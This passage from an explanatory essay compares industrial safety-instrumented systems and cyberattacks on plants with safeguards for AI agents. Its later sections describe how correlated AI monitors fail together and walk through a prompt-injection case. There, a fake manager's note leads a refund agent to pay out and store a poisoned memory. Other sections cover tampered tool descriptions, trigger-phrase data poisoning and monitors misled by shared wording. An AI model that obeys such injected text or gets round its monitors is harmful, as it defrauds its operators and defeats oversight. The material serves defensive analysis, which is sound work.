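One-out-of-two voting protects best but trips most often. Two-out-of-two voting trips least often but protects worst, even worse than a single sensor. Two-out-of-three voting comes close to the best figure in both columns. It is a common compromise because it tolerates either a dead sensor or a false alarm from one sensor, whereas each two-sensor scheme tolerates only one of these faults. It needs a third sensor, but sensors are relatively cheap. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a software manual, notes that designers use the equivalent valve arrangement less because it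 is expensive.

The formulas for spurious trips are less settled than those for failure on demand. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, compares published formulas for one-out-of-two voting. Their results range from 1.95S to 2.05S when b is 5%, a difference that hardly matters in practice. More seriously, the low spurious trip rates for two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting depend on someone noticing the first false alarm. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* suggests a discrepancy alarm, which sounds when the sensors disagree. Without one, a faulty sensor can keep voting for a shutdown for months, and the next false alarm from another sensor stops the plant.

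The table also covers only the sensors. To get the figure for the whole function, engineers add the probabilities for the sensors, the logic solver and the valve. If the pipeline has a single shutoff valve with the same L as a sensor, the valve contributes 0.0088 regardless of how the sensors vote. Excluding the logic solver, going from one sensor to three then cuts the combined probability only from about 0.0175 to 0.0095. Ye's pipeline has a second shutoff valve for this reason, and closing either valve stops the flow.

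### Failures with a shared cause

In the example, common causes account for 81% of the failure probability of one-out-of-two voting and 59% for two-out-of-three, even though only one failure in twenty has a shared cause. The independent part is small because it requires two separate failures in the same year. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that common causes make up about 87% of the total in a two-out-of-three case with half the failure rate and a beta factor of 10%.

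The result therefore depends heavily on the beta factor b, which is hard to estimate. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a paper on nuclear power plants, describes a checklist method by Humphreys that scores a design from A to E in eight categories. A design that scores A in every category gets a beta factor of 0.3, and one that scores E in every category gets 0.001. The assessor's answers can change the estimate by a factor of up to 300.

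Field data suggest that engineers have been too optimistic about common-cause failures. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. They suggest beta factors of 15% for process sensors and 12% for shutdown valves, where an industry handbook had given 6% and 5%. The installations differed greatly, and some had no common-cause failures in certain groups of equipment, so an average may not describe a particular plant well.

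Raising b to 15% in the worked example increases the probability that two-out-of-three voting fails on demand from 0.00074 to 0.0016. That moves the sensors from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range, although each sensor is as reliable as before. A fourth or fifth identical sensor would barely help, because the common-cause term stays at 0.0013 however many sensors there are. Using sensors that work on a different principle, or having different people calibrate them, would help more.

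The simple model also assumes that a shared cause disables every sensor at once. NTNU's chapter describes a refinement, the PDS method, which allows for causes that disable only some of them. Two-out-of-three voting looks worse under this method because it fails when any two sensors are lost. The method doubles the common-cause term for that scheme and leaves it unchanged for one-out-of-two.

### Production and protection

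Production availability is the share of time the plant makes its product, while protection availability is the share of time the safety function would work if needed. In the worked example, a single pressure sensor leaves the pipeline unprotected for 77 hours in an average year, while production continues normally. If the pressure rises too high when the protection is available, the shutoff valve closes and production stops.

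An instruction to put availability first could mean keeping the plant running or keeping its protection working. A manager who took it to mean production would choose two-out-of-two voting, which trips once in 454 years but leaves the pipe unprotected for 153 hours a year. One-out-of-two voting would better fit the other meaning, because it cuts the unprotected time to five hours a year, though it trips about 40 times as often.

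The first part of ISA's 62443 security standard makes this confusion easy because it defines industrial control systems to include both basic process control and safety-instrumented functions, "whether they are physically separate or integrated". A single ranking of objectives then covers both the equipment that keeps the plant running and the equipment that stops it. Reliability engineers are more careful. For example, SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) treats safety unavailability and loss of production under separate headings.

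Reliability engineers classify a needless shutdown differently depending on their purpose. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that IEC 61508 classes it as a safe failure, because the process normally ends up in a safe state. OREDA, a reliability database for the oil and gas industry, classes it as a critical failure, because production stops.

When a safety system needs repair, operators must choose between production and protection. In another example from Lundteigen and Rausand, hidden faults leave a one-out-of-two system unable to act 0.0026% of the time. If a repair takes a month and technicians disconnect the whole system while the process keeps running, this adds another 0.146%, more than 50 times as much. Stopping the plant during the repair avoids this increase. IEC allows production to continue during a repair in some cases, but where a function depends entirely on the faulty part,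 other measures must provide at least as much protection until the part is repaired.

Too many spurious trips can reduce the protection a safety system provides. Ye warns that operators lose trust in a function that trips too often and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Investigating a trip and restarting the process also give people more chances to make mistakes, and Lundteigen and Rausand add that shutdowns and start-ups put extra stress on equipment. Occasionally a false alarm directly causes an accident, as when an airbag inflates in front of someone driving normally. IEC 61511 therefore requires engineers to specify a maximum spurious-trip rate for the system.

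### Monitors that vote on an agent

A company could build a similar arrangement around an AI agent. The agent would correspond to the ordinary controller, the monitors to the sensors and logic solver, and the stop control to the shutoff valve. Monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that check the agent's proposed actions. The company might have three monitors and halt the agent when two of them flag an action.

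A monitor judges each action separately, so its failure probability is simpler to calculate than that of a sensor that may have been broken since its last test. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of dangerous actions, and either one can stop the agent. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of dangerous actions. But suppose half of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects both. Both then miss 5% of dangerous actions because of the shared cause and another 0.25% through independent mistakes, for a total of 5.25%. Adding the second monitor roughly halves the misses, instead of reducing them tenfold as it would if all the mistakes were independent. Ten monitors that shared the same cause would still miss at least 5%.

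The 10% and the half are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a large shared part in many designs. Three copies of the same language model have the same training and blind spots, and here they also get the same instructions and text. If the online shop's refund agent and all three monitors read a complaint that contains a prompt injection, wording that misleads one monitor will often mislead the others. Random variation may occasionally make one monitor disagree, but the shop shouldn't treat the three answers as independent.

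Different models can also fail together if they share an input. Suppose the waterworks hires three companies to monitor its dosing agent, each with its own model, but all three models rely on the same chlorine meter. If the meter is falsified to read too high, all three will approve a dose that is too low. A second meter from another manufacturer, on a different pipe connection, would protect the town better than a fourth model.

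IEC asks engineers to assess whether their layers of protection are independent, diverse and physically separate, and whether one event, such as dirt plugging both a sensor and a relief valve, could defeat several of them. These questions about common causes also apply well to AI agents. For the refund agent, a useful second monitor might be a short conventional program that adds up the payments in the shop's ledger and halts the agent when the total for the hour passes £2,000. This program would miss a single fraudulent refund of £150 but catch enough of them within an hour to pass the limit. Because it never reads the complaints, their wording could not prevent it from halting the agent.

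The control that stops the agent needs as much attention as a plant's shutoff valve. If all the monitors send their votes to one program and that program fails to cancel the agent's access, even accurate votes won't stop the agent. The shop could copy de-energise-to-trip by giving the agent a payment credential that expires every five minutes unless the monitoring system renews it. A crash in the monitoring system would then stop refunds automatically. Staff could also run a weekly proof test by feeding the monitors a harmless fake fraud and checking that payments stop.

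### Where the comparison breaks down

Hauge and colleagues could estimate failure rates because oil companies had thousands of similar valves and sensors and years of maintenance records. An AI monitor has no comparable history, and its supplier may replace the underlying model before one accumulates. The company can test how many dangerous actions the monitor misses, but the result applies only to the kinds of action tested. A monitor's mistakes are also mostly systematic in IEC's sense, because the same input tends to produce the same mistake. According to NTNU's chapter, IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. The voting formulas show which designs are worth avoiding, but they cannot support a claim that a set of monitors has reached SIL 2.

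The demand rate is also very different. The pipeline may need its safety function once a decade, so a function that fails one time in 100 is quite good. But people try to cheat the refund agent every day, and if 100 try each day and the monitors miss 1% of attempts, the shop loses money about once a day.

Unlike corrosion or a pressure surge, an attacker can search for a pattern that two different sensors both miss. A fraudster, for example, can keep rewording a complaint until it gets through. If the monitors miss 1% of attempts, 100 independent tries have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Each success also shows the fraudster what to send next time, so the miss rate rises with use.

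The next edition of IEC 61508 will not close this gap. It should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft of its software part includes AI software in its scope, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, published by BSI, the British standards body. But another scope statement from the drafts, also published by BSI, excludes precautions against unauthorised people who might damage the safety functions. A company that uses an AI monitor as a safety device will have to address attackers under separate security rules.

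The hardest difference to overcome is that an SIS guards against hazards that engineers listed beforehand. IEC requires them to specify every safety function, the safe state for each, the trip points, and how often they expect a demand. Engineers can do much of this for the dosing agent, because chlorine can harm people in only a few, measurable ways. The refund agent is harder, because a limit on payments does not detect when the agent wrongly turns away honest customers. Nobody can list every hazard for a general-purpose agent that can write programs, send messages and open accounts, so its monitors have to judge whether each new action is dangerous instead of comparing a pressure reading with 48 bar.

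## What industrial incidents show about each property

In 2017 intruders reprogrammed the safety-instrumented system of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. This violated integrity, but the plant shut down in response, which led investigators to the intruders.

IOActive cites this attack, known as Triton after the malware, along with Stuxnet and a 2016 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, to argue that the most capable attackers have consistently targeted integrity. If that is right, a plant that ranks availability first is weakest where its most dangerous opponents strike. The incident reports support only part of this argument, and ordinary incidents, which are far more numerous, mostly involve lost availability.

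### Triton

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) names the site as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. By May 2017, the intruders had got into its office network through a badly configured firewall. From there they reached the Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric.

On 2 June one of these controllers tripped and halted the refinery. E&E News, an energy news service that reconstructed the case from interviews and unpublished documents, reports that everything else seemed to be working normally. Schneider's specialists ran tests on site, took the controller back to their laboratory, found nothing very unusual and blamed a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after a week, and the intruders kept their access for another two months.

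The safety system shut the plant down again on the evening of 4 August. Idaho National Laboratory says six controllers started the shutdown, while E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems acted and that at least six controllers were infected. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

The cause was a check inside the controllers. Each has redundant processors that compare their copies of the program, and when the copies failed the comparison, the controller brought the process to a safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to industry, attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. This time the company investigated further and found the intruders.

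E&E News and Idaho National Laboratory describe the August shutdown as an effort to prevent a gas release and an explosion. That is hard to reconcile with the FBI's explanation and with the fact that operators saw nothing wrong. In terms of the process, the trip was probably spurious, because no pressure or temperature had crossed a limit. The danger was that the safety system might have failed the next time the refinery needed it. If Schneider had designed the controllers to keep running when their processors disagreed, the refinery would have avoided two shutdowns but kept a compromised safety system.

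The attackers' goal is less clear. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* announces the indictment of a programmer at a Russian military research institute. It alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared normal. This is only an allegation, and the malware never achieved this. Sources told E&E News that the intruders had not meant to set off the controllers in August and were trying to keep their access until the right moment.

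*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes the potential impact of the Triton malware as a loss of safety and the actual impact as lost production. It adds that researchers have confirmed the malware's capability in test environments. *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, ranks Triton above earlier industrial malware because it could take control of a safety system.

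Nobody was hurt. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000 for the ten days after the August trip. That seems far too low for the complete shutdown it describes, because E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day. E&E News also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which fits the $938,000 figure better, though that part must have been small.

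The June trip was the best chance to catch the attack early. Jeffries and colleagues think operators need training to recognise a possible cyberattack when they deal with a system fault. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 traces that the intruders left before the August shutdown and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them.

### Maroochy and Stuxnet

In early 2000, some sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, didn't run when they should have, and some alarms never reached the central computer. The council had recently installed a radio-controlled system, so its staff and contractors first suspected faults in the installation. An engineer who studied the radio traffic eventually concluded that a person was sending the commands. The culprit, Vitek Boden, had worked for the contractor that installed the equipment and had failed to get a job with the council.

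About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel, and killed marine life. Boden's commands violated integrity, but the sewage spilled because the pumps were unavailable. Shutting the whole system down would not have helped, because households would have kept producing sewage.

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers found in 2010, caused harm that depended on false data. It altered the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. According to IOActive, it drove the centrifuges outside their safe limits while operators watched normal readings for months. Shutting the centrifuges down would have raised the alarm almost immediately. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated the loss at about 1,000 centrifuges.

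This account rests mainly on Stuxnet's code and on international inspectors' counts of centrifuges, because Iran has never published a full investigation. The code is good evidence of what the attackers designed Stuxnet to do, but weaker evidence of what the operators saw and when they became suspicious. Centrifuges also broke for ordinary reasons, so Stuxnet may not explain every drop in the inspectors' counts.

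### The Ukrainian power cuts

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) relies on interviews with the companies' staff because the American team could not examine the technical evidence itself. The attacks began within half an hour of one another. In each, the intruders remotely opened circuit breakers through the company's own remote-access or control software, probably using credentials they had stolen earlier.

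*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) reports that intruders took over workstations and locked the operators out. They also disabled the devices that carry commands to the substations, so operators who regained a workstation still could not close the breakers from it. The power companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours.

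According to SANS and E-ISAC, the intruders caused the blackout by using the control system much as an operator would. Early reports blamed the malware that investigators found at all three companies. SANS and E-ISAC say the malware helped the intruders get in and slowed the recovery, but couldn't have caused the outage alone. They rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached a small share of the country's consumers.

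In December 2016 attackers used malware that researchers call Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE to operate power grid equipment. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes the result as a relatively brief blackout at one substation in Kyiv, unimpressive compared with what the malware could have done.

The attackers' main aim may have been something more destructive than the blackout. Dragos, an industrial security company, later pointed out that the malware also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a fault makes the current dangerous. SecurityWeek reports that Dragos researcher Joe Slowik believes the attackers wanted wider outages and physical damage. If operators had hurried to restore power while the relays were disabled, a fault could have destroyed the unprotected equipment. This part of the attack failed, so the attackers' intention can only be inferred,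 though the inference is reasonable.

The attackers tried to disable the protective relays with a denial-of-service attack, which makes a device stop responding. This was an attack on the availability of the grid's protection, and its purpose would have been to make a running grid more dangerous.

Another power cut followed in late 2022. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), who investigated it for the security company Mandiant, found that a Russia-linked group had probably tripped a Ukrainian organisation's substation breakers by misusing tools already in its control system. The outage coincided with missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine.

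### Norway and Poland in 2025

In April 2025 someone opened a valve at a dam on Lake Risevatnet in western Norway and left it open for about four hours, releasing roughly 500 extra litres per second. The riverbed could carry about 40 times that flow, and nobody was hurt. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. A weak password seems to have been enough to let them in, so an unauthorised command is not by itself a sign of a sophisticated attacker.

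The attacks on Poland that December were much larger. On the 29th, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national response teams, compares the attacks to arson.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers corrupted or deleted the software of devices that connect each site to the local grid operator. The grid operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculates that Poland's grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

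In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays. A wind farm can keep generating with a disabled relay, but an electrical fault may then do more damage. Availability did not fall if measured only by the electricity reaching the grid, but the sites had lost remote control and some had lost part of their protection.

The larger heat and power plant serves nearly half a million customers. Intruders stole information from it and explored its systems for months before trying to erase its computers. Security software blocked the attempt.

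The smaller plant fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the intrusion from a wind farm, over a private mobile network, to the plant's control system. Staff found several controllers stopped and locked with a password they did not know. A steam turbine and a water treatment system had shut down. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and the 50,000 residents the plant serves kept their heating.

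Contractors were doing maintenance there that day, so the company assumed they had caused the interruption by mistake and reported it to CERT Polska only for information. Because CERT Polska knew about the other attacks, it treated the case as a possible attack from the start, and more than three months of analysis confirmed that it was one. Without the other attacks, the interruption might have been recorded as a contractor's error.

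Resetting the controllers quickly restored the plant's operation but erased their logs, and the manufacturer, Siemens, confirmed that nobody could recover the data. The attacker was still in the network when the staff began repairs at about 7:30 in the morning, and stayed until after ten. The staff had good reason to hurry in late December, but they were reloading programs into a system that the attacker could still reach.

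### Colonial Pipeline's decision to stop

Colonial Pipeline carries close to half the fuel the US East Coast uses. Early on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in its business network. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the US Senate that staff began shutting down the pipeline about an hour later to keep the malware from reaching the control system. All 5,500 miles had stopped within about 15 minutes.

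The criminals had stolen data and encrypted files in the business systems. American authorities said at the time that they had no indication that the attack had directly affected the control systems. As far as anyone has reported, the pumps, valves and sensors would have kept working, and the fuel stopped flowing because the company chose to stop it.

The restart began five days later. By then drivers were panic buying, and thousands of filling stations had run dry. These shortages were the main public harm of the attack, and they came from the precautionary shutdown. The decision may still have been right, because at six in the morning the staff did not know how far the intruders had gone, and a pipeline full of petrol is safer stopped than running under someone else's control.

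Better preparation might have made Colonial's precautionary shutdown much less disruptive. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, largely over failures in how Colonial managed its control room. It argued that the company had not planned adequately for manual operation, and that this had worsened the shortages. A company that can confirm within a few hours that its control system is clean, or run the pipeline by hand in the meantime, can stop with less disruption than Colonial could.

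In both the Colonial and Triton incidents, operations stopped and nobody at the site was hurt. But in the Triton incident, the Saudi refinery stopped because its safety controllers had detected a mismatch in their own programs, whereas Colonial stopped because of a suspicion about an adjacent network. The refinery's customers could also tolerate a ten-day stoppage more easily than motorists could tolerate Colonial's five-day one.

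### Whether capable attackers choose integrity

The strength of IOActive's claim depends on whether one classifies an attack by its means or its effect. "Integrity" below has its narrow meaning, which covers unauthorised commands.

| Incident | By means | By effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Integrity: unauthorised pump commands | Availability of pumps and alarms |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Integrity: altered programs and false readings | Integrity of the process, then broken centrifuges |
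| Ukraine, 2015 | Integrity: unauthorised breaker commands | Availability of electricity |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Integrity: unauthorised breaker commands; also a failed availability attack on relays | Availability of electricity |
| Triton, 2017 | Integrity: altered safety programs | Availability of production, after the trip |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Integrity and confidentiality: encrypted and stolen office files | Availability of fuel, after the company's halt |
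| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Integrity: unauthorised valve command | Integrity of the flow: too much water released |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Integrity: corrupted device software | Availability of remote control and some relays |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Integrity: unauthorised stop commands | Availability of a turbine and water treatment |

If attacks are classified by the means used, IOActive is right that all three of its examples are integrity attacks, but almost any other attack would count as one too. An attacker who wants to affect a control system from outside nearly always has to send a command or change a program without authority, and even ransomware alters files. Because this classification puts Stuxnet in the same category as ordinary ransomware, it can't be used to determine what the most capable attackers prefer.

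The claim is mostly wrong if attacks are judged by their effect. The 2016 attack on Ukraine cut the power, and customers noticed at once. IOActive contrasts sending commands to substation equipment with "simply cutting power", but the attackers cut the power by sending those commands. Capable attackers also caused obvious outages in Ukraine in 2015 and 2022.

IOActive's explanation for the supposed preference is that an outage triggers an immediate response, whereas tampering that looks like normal operation can last. This fits Stuxnet well, and it also fits the apparent plan behind Triton, where the danger would have come from a plant running with its protection disabled. It doesn't fit the attacks on Ukraine's breakers or Poland's wind farms, where the attackers didn't try to make operations look normal once they struck.

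The explanation also assumes that people who respond to an outage will recognise an attack, but they may not. Schneider's engineers responded promptly to the trip in June 2017 and missed the intruders. The Polish heat plant blamed its contractor, and Maroochy's staff suspected the new equipment.

Classifying attacks by their means is more useful to a utility choosing which defences to buy. Better checks on who may send a command or load a program would have hindered nearly every attack in the table, including the ones that caused blackouts, so even a plant operator who cares only about availability has reason to spend heavily on integrity. Classifying attacks by their effect is more useful to an operator who suspects tampering and has to decide whether to stop. A refinery can usually accept the lost production, but an electricity distributor that cuts everyone off as a precaution causes the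 blackout an attack might have caused.

### Ransomware and ordinary stoppages

Most attacks on industrial companies resemble the Colonial attack far more than Stuxnet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* (2026) reports Dragos's count of 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware in 2025, up from 1,693 in 2024. The 2025 count averages about nine organisations a day, while the table lists nine incidents over 25 years. Manufacturers were the most frequent targets.

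The stoppages can be very expensive. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its own systems to contain a cyberattack at the end of August 2025, as Colonial had done, and did not begin to restart production until October. The attackers did not need to tamper with assembly-line robots to stop production. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion, much of it borne by suppliers and dealers.

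Dragos's figure should be read with care because a ransomware attack does not necessarily stop production. Infosecurity Magazine describes a 49% rise, from 80 to 119, in the number of groups that target industrial organisations, whereas the press release for Dragos's annual review (Dragos, 2026) describes a 49% rise in groups "with reach into OT environments". A group that encrypts a factory's payroll has attacked an industrial organisation, but the factory may continue production.

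Official counts are smaller. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 218 ransomware complaints from the critical manufacturing sector in 2023. It counts only victims who file complaints, most of them American, while Dragos counts worldwide. Dragos also sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason to treat its totals cautiously, but the official figures also show that ransomware is common.

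Neither count by itself can show that availability fails more often than integrity, because a list of ransomware victims doesn't include falsified sensor readings. But publicly known attacks that altered a physical process are so few compared with the listed ransomware victims that loss of availability is almost certainly more common among known attacks. Counting equipment faults and bad updates, which need no attacker, would probably widen the gap.

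Many ransomware gangs also steal files before encrypting them, and threaten to publish the stolen copies if the victim doesn't pay. Counting only stopped production therefore leaves out a good deal of lost confidentiality.

### Attacks that nobody counts

Known attacks are a poor sample of all attacks, because an outage is obvious but a changed program may run for years before anyone compares it with the original. Triton was discovered because its developers made mistakes, and a more careful version might still be in the refinery's controllers.

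The difference in detection could greatly distort the totals. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose investigators recognise nine in ten attacks that cause an outage and only one in ten that silently alter a process. If they know of 90 outages and five silent alterations, the true numbers are 100 and 50, so the ratio is two to one instead of the apparent 18 to one.

Incident records also miss outages. A company that restores its systems from backups, or quietly pays a ransom, often has little reason to tell anyone. Lists compiled from the websites where gangs name their victims tend to miss those who pay quickly, because the gangs use these sites to pressure victims who haven't paid. Other outages are recorded with the wrong cause, as the one at the Polish heat plant nearly was. CERT Polska therefore wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

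By contrast, someone who learned about industrial security from conference talks would greatly overestimate how often attackers falsify a process. Researchers write long papers about new malware that attacks centrifuges or safety controllers, and speakers repeat these cases for years. Hardly anyone gives a talk about a bottling plant that lost its scheduling software for three days.

Undetected attacks make any precise ratio doubtful, but they are weak evidence for putting integrity first. Tampering that causes serious physical damage leaves broken machines or injured people, which somebody usually investigates. Tampering that stays hidden has either done little harm so far or been mistaken for an accident. Triton, if it had stayed hidden, would have done little harm until the refinery needed its safety system.

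## How altered inputs become wrong actions in an AI agent

The intruders at the Saudi refinery spent months inside the company's networks before reprogramming its safety controllers. A fraudster who wants money from the online shop's refund agent only has to send it a message, because the agent's job is to read messages from strangers.

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, analyse such attacks using the OODA loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. A pilot observes, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, then starts again. Boyd's pilots tried to interfere with an opponent's loop by completing their own faster. An attacker can interfere with an AI agent's loop more simply, by supplying what the agent observes. Many agents also store what they have learned, which adds a fifth step.

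### From a complaint to a payment

Suppose a customer bought a £180 coffee machine that works perfectly. The customer complains of a scratched lid and, in a paragraph that looks like an internal note, claims that a manager has seen the photographs and approved a full refund.

1. Observe: the agent loads the complaint, the order record and the refund policy into one long text.
2. Interpret: the language model treats the customer's paragraph as a manager's decision.
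3. Decide: the policy allows any refund that a manager has approved, so the model plans a full refund.
4. Act: £180 is below the £200 limit, so the permission check passes and the payment system pays.
5. Remember: the agent stores a note that managers approve full refunds for scratched lids, and applies it to the next such complaint.

Only the second step contains a mistake, and every later step follows sensibly from a false premise. The stored note is also hard to remove. Raghavan and Schneier point out that a summary of an agent's history can retain the injected text, while deleting the history erases everything else the agent had learned.

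A false reading passes through the same steps at the waterworks. The altered meter shows double the true chlorine level. The dosing agent observes this reading, interprets it as too much chlorine, decides on a lower dose and sends the pump a new set point within the operators' limits. The agent has only the same meter to check whether the change worked, so the feedback that would normally reveal a mistake makes this one look correct. If the agent keeps a record of which doses suit which conditions, it stores a dose that is too low and may use it again after a technician has repaired the meter.

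### What the logs contain

An investigator who opened the two agents' logs the next morning would find something like this:

| Log entry | Refund agent | Dosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Complaint from the contact form | Chlorine at 2.0 mg per litre |
| Reason | Manager approved full refund | Chlorine above target |
| Permission check | Passed: under £200 | Passed: dose within limits |
| Action | £180 paid with the agent's credential | Set point lowered |
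| Result | Payment confirmed | Chlorine at 1.0 mg per litre |

Each agent used its own valid credential and stayed within its limits, and a payment system or a pump controller checks only these two things to decide whether a command is authorised. *SoK* examines whether reviewers can trust an agent's logs, since an attacker might alter them to hide an attack. These attackers have not touched the logs, which contain no signs of an attack to hide.

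Raghavan and Schneier call such an attack "indistinguishable from normal operation because it is normal operation". That is true of the log entries, but the organisation may still detect the attack if somebody thinks to check evidence that the agent never handled. The shop can ask its managers whether any of them approved the refund. A chemist at the waterworks might notice that the dose has fallen sharply although the flow and temperature have not changed.

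### The case for putting integrity first

Raghavan and Schneier conclude that today's agents lack integrity. An agent is useful because it reads web pages, e-mails and documents that its owner doesn't control, so cutting off those sources would defeat its purpose. Inside the model, text from every source becomes one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and nothing marks some tokens as more authoritative than others. If the shop puts special markers around customers' words, an attacker can type the same markers, and if it tells the model to rank instructions by source, the attacker can claim a high-ranking source. The same text can also mislead a second model that checks the first.

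Attacks can also begin elsewhere in the loop. An attacker can plant text on public websites so that a future model learns to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, or change a tool's description so that a harmless-looking database query sends the data to the attacker.

They conclude that agents face a trilemma, in which an agent can have any two of speed, intelligence and security, but not all three. Careful checking makes an agent slow because, in their view, AI can't do the checking. An agent that is both fast and secure must have deliberately limited abilities.

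Schneier made the case again at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), he said the early web was about availability, the present one emphasises confidentiality, and an AI-driven web will depend on integrity. His claim is mainly that integrity has been neglected, much like Dale Peterson's claim about industrial control systems. That is a good reason to spend more on integrity, but not a reason for an operator to stop a pump whenever a reading looks odd.

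Schneier also said that, without integrity, no company should let AI access its sensitive data. This is a better argument for a ranking, because it implies that the other properties depend on integrity. If an agent obeys whoever wrote the last document it read, that person can make it leak files or stop working. The dependence is only partial, though, because a refund agent that nobody can manipulate still stops when the payment server crashes.

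The essay overstates its case when it claims that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A commenter on Schneier's blog replied that people do this all the time, since shops and hospitals run on fallible humans. Engineers do it too when they accept a reading only if two of three sensors agree, although voting among copies of a model gives little protection against a wording that makes every copy fail.

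### CrowdStrike and the meaning of integrity

How much of this to accept depends on what "integrity" covers. Schneier says it "is about being correct", and one example in his talk involved no attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Schneier called this "definitely an integrity failure".

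CrowdStrike had written the faulty file itself and sent it through its usual channel, so a check for tampering would have passed it. Integrity in the narrow sense, which concerns unauthorised changes, had therefore not failed. The customers lost the availability of their computers.

The wide sense of integrity has some merit, because certain remedies work whatever the cause. Schneier counts the undo button and rebooting a PC as integrity mechanisms, and undoing a change helps after a mistake as well as after an attack. But if integrity means correctness, nobody could oppose "integrity first", and the phrase obscures the practical choice between guarding against attacks and guarding against mistakes. A digital signature can block a stranger's update, but it would not have stopped CrowdStrike's own faulty one. Testing on a few hundred computers would have caught that fault, though it could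 miss malicious code that stays inactive for a month.

The wide sense also covers bad decisions made from good information. Suppose an honest customer reports a leaking machine and the order record is accurate, but the refund agent refuses the claim because it has confused the two-year guarantee with the 30-day return period. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that models make such mistakes even when all their data is trustworthy. Raghavan and Schneier want "semantic integrity", which would require verifying an agent's interpretation as well as its data, but they present this as an open problem and offer no method.

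Surveys from 2026 deal with the breadth of the word by dividing it. Baek and colleagues define four kinds of integrity:

- goal integrity, meaning that no attacker has redirected the agent from its authorised objective;
- state and knowledge integrity, which protects its observations and memory from unauthorised changes;
- action and authorisation integrity, meaning that its actions comply with the authority people have delegated to it;
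- interaction and trust integrity, meaning that it gives each message only the authority its source deserves.

The false manager's note violates interaction and trust integrity, and the lesson the agent then stores damages its knowledge. The altered chlorine meter violates state and knowledge integrity from the start. Baek and colleagues list physical safety separately.

Of the 15 threat families they find in an agent's own functions, 12 violate some kind of integrity, two violate confidentiality and one violates availability. These numbers partly reflect how finely the survey divides integrity, and they don't measure damage. Baek and colleagues call all three properties fundamental, and *SoK* calls all three relevant. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists them side by side and extends integrity to include the model's own mistakes. It also adds a fourth goal, contextual security,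 which means that only material belonging to the user's task should influence the agent. These surveys give integrity much attention, but the argument for ranking it first comes from Schneier and Raghavan.

### Labels that travel with the data

If a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data, its owner can stop relying on it to do so. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, let the model propose actions but have an ordinary program decide which to allow. The decision depends only on where a message came from, not on its wording. Information-flow control, as this technique is called, is much older than language models, and its rule for untrusted data resembles Biba's.

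Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, describe a procedure that would work like this for the refund agent:

1. A wrapper around each tool labels the data that the tool fetches. It marks the order record as trusted and the complaint as untrusted.
2. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data takes the worst of their labels, so a summary of the order record and the complaint is untrusted.
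3. FIDES keeps the complaint in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text.
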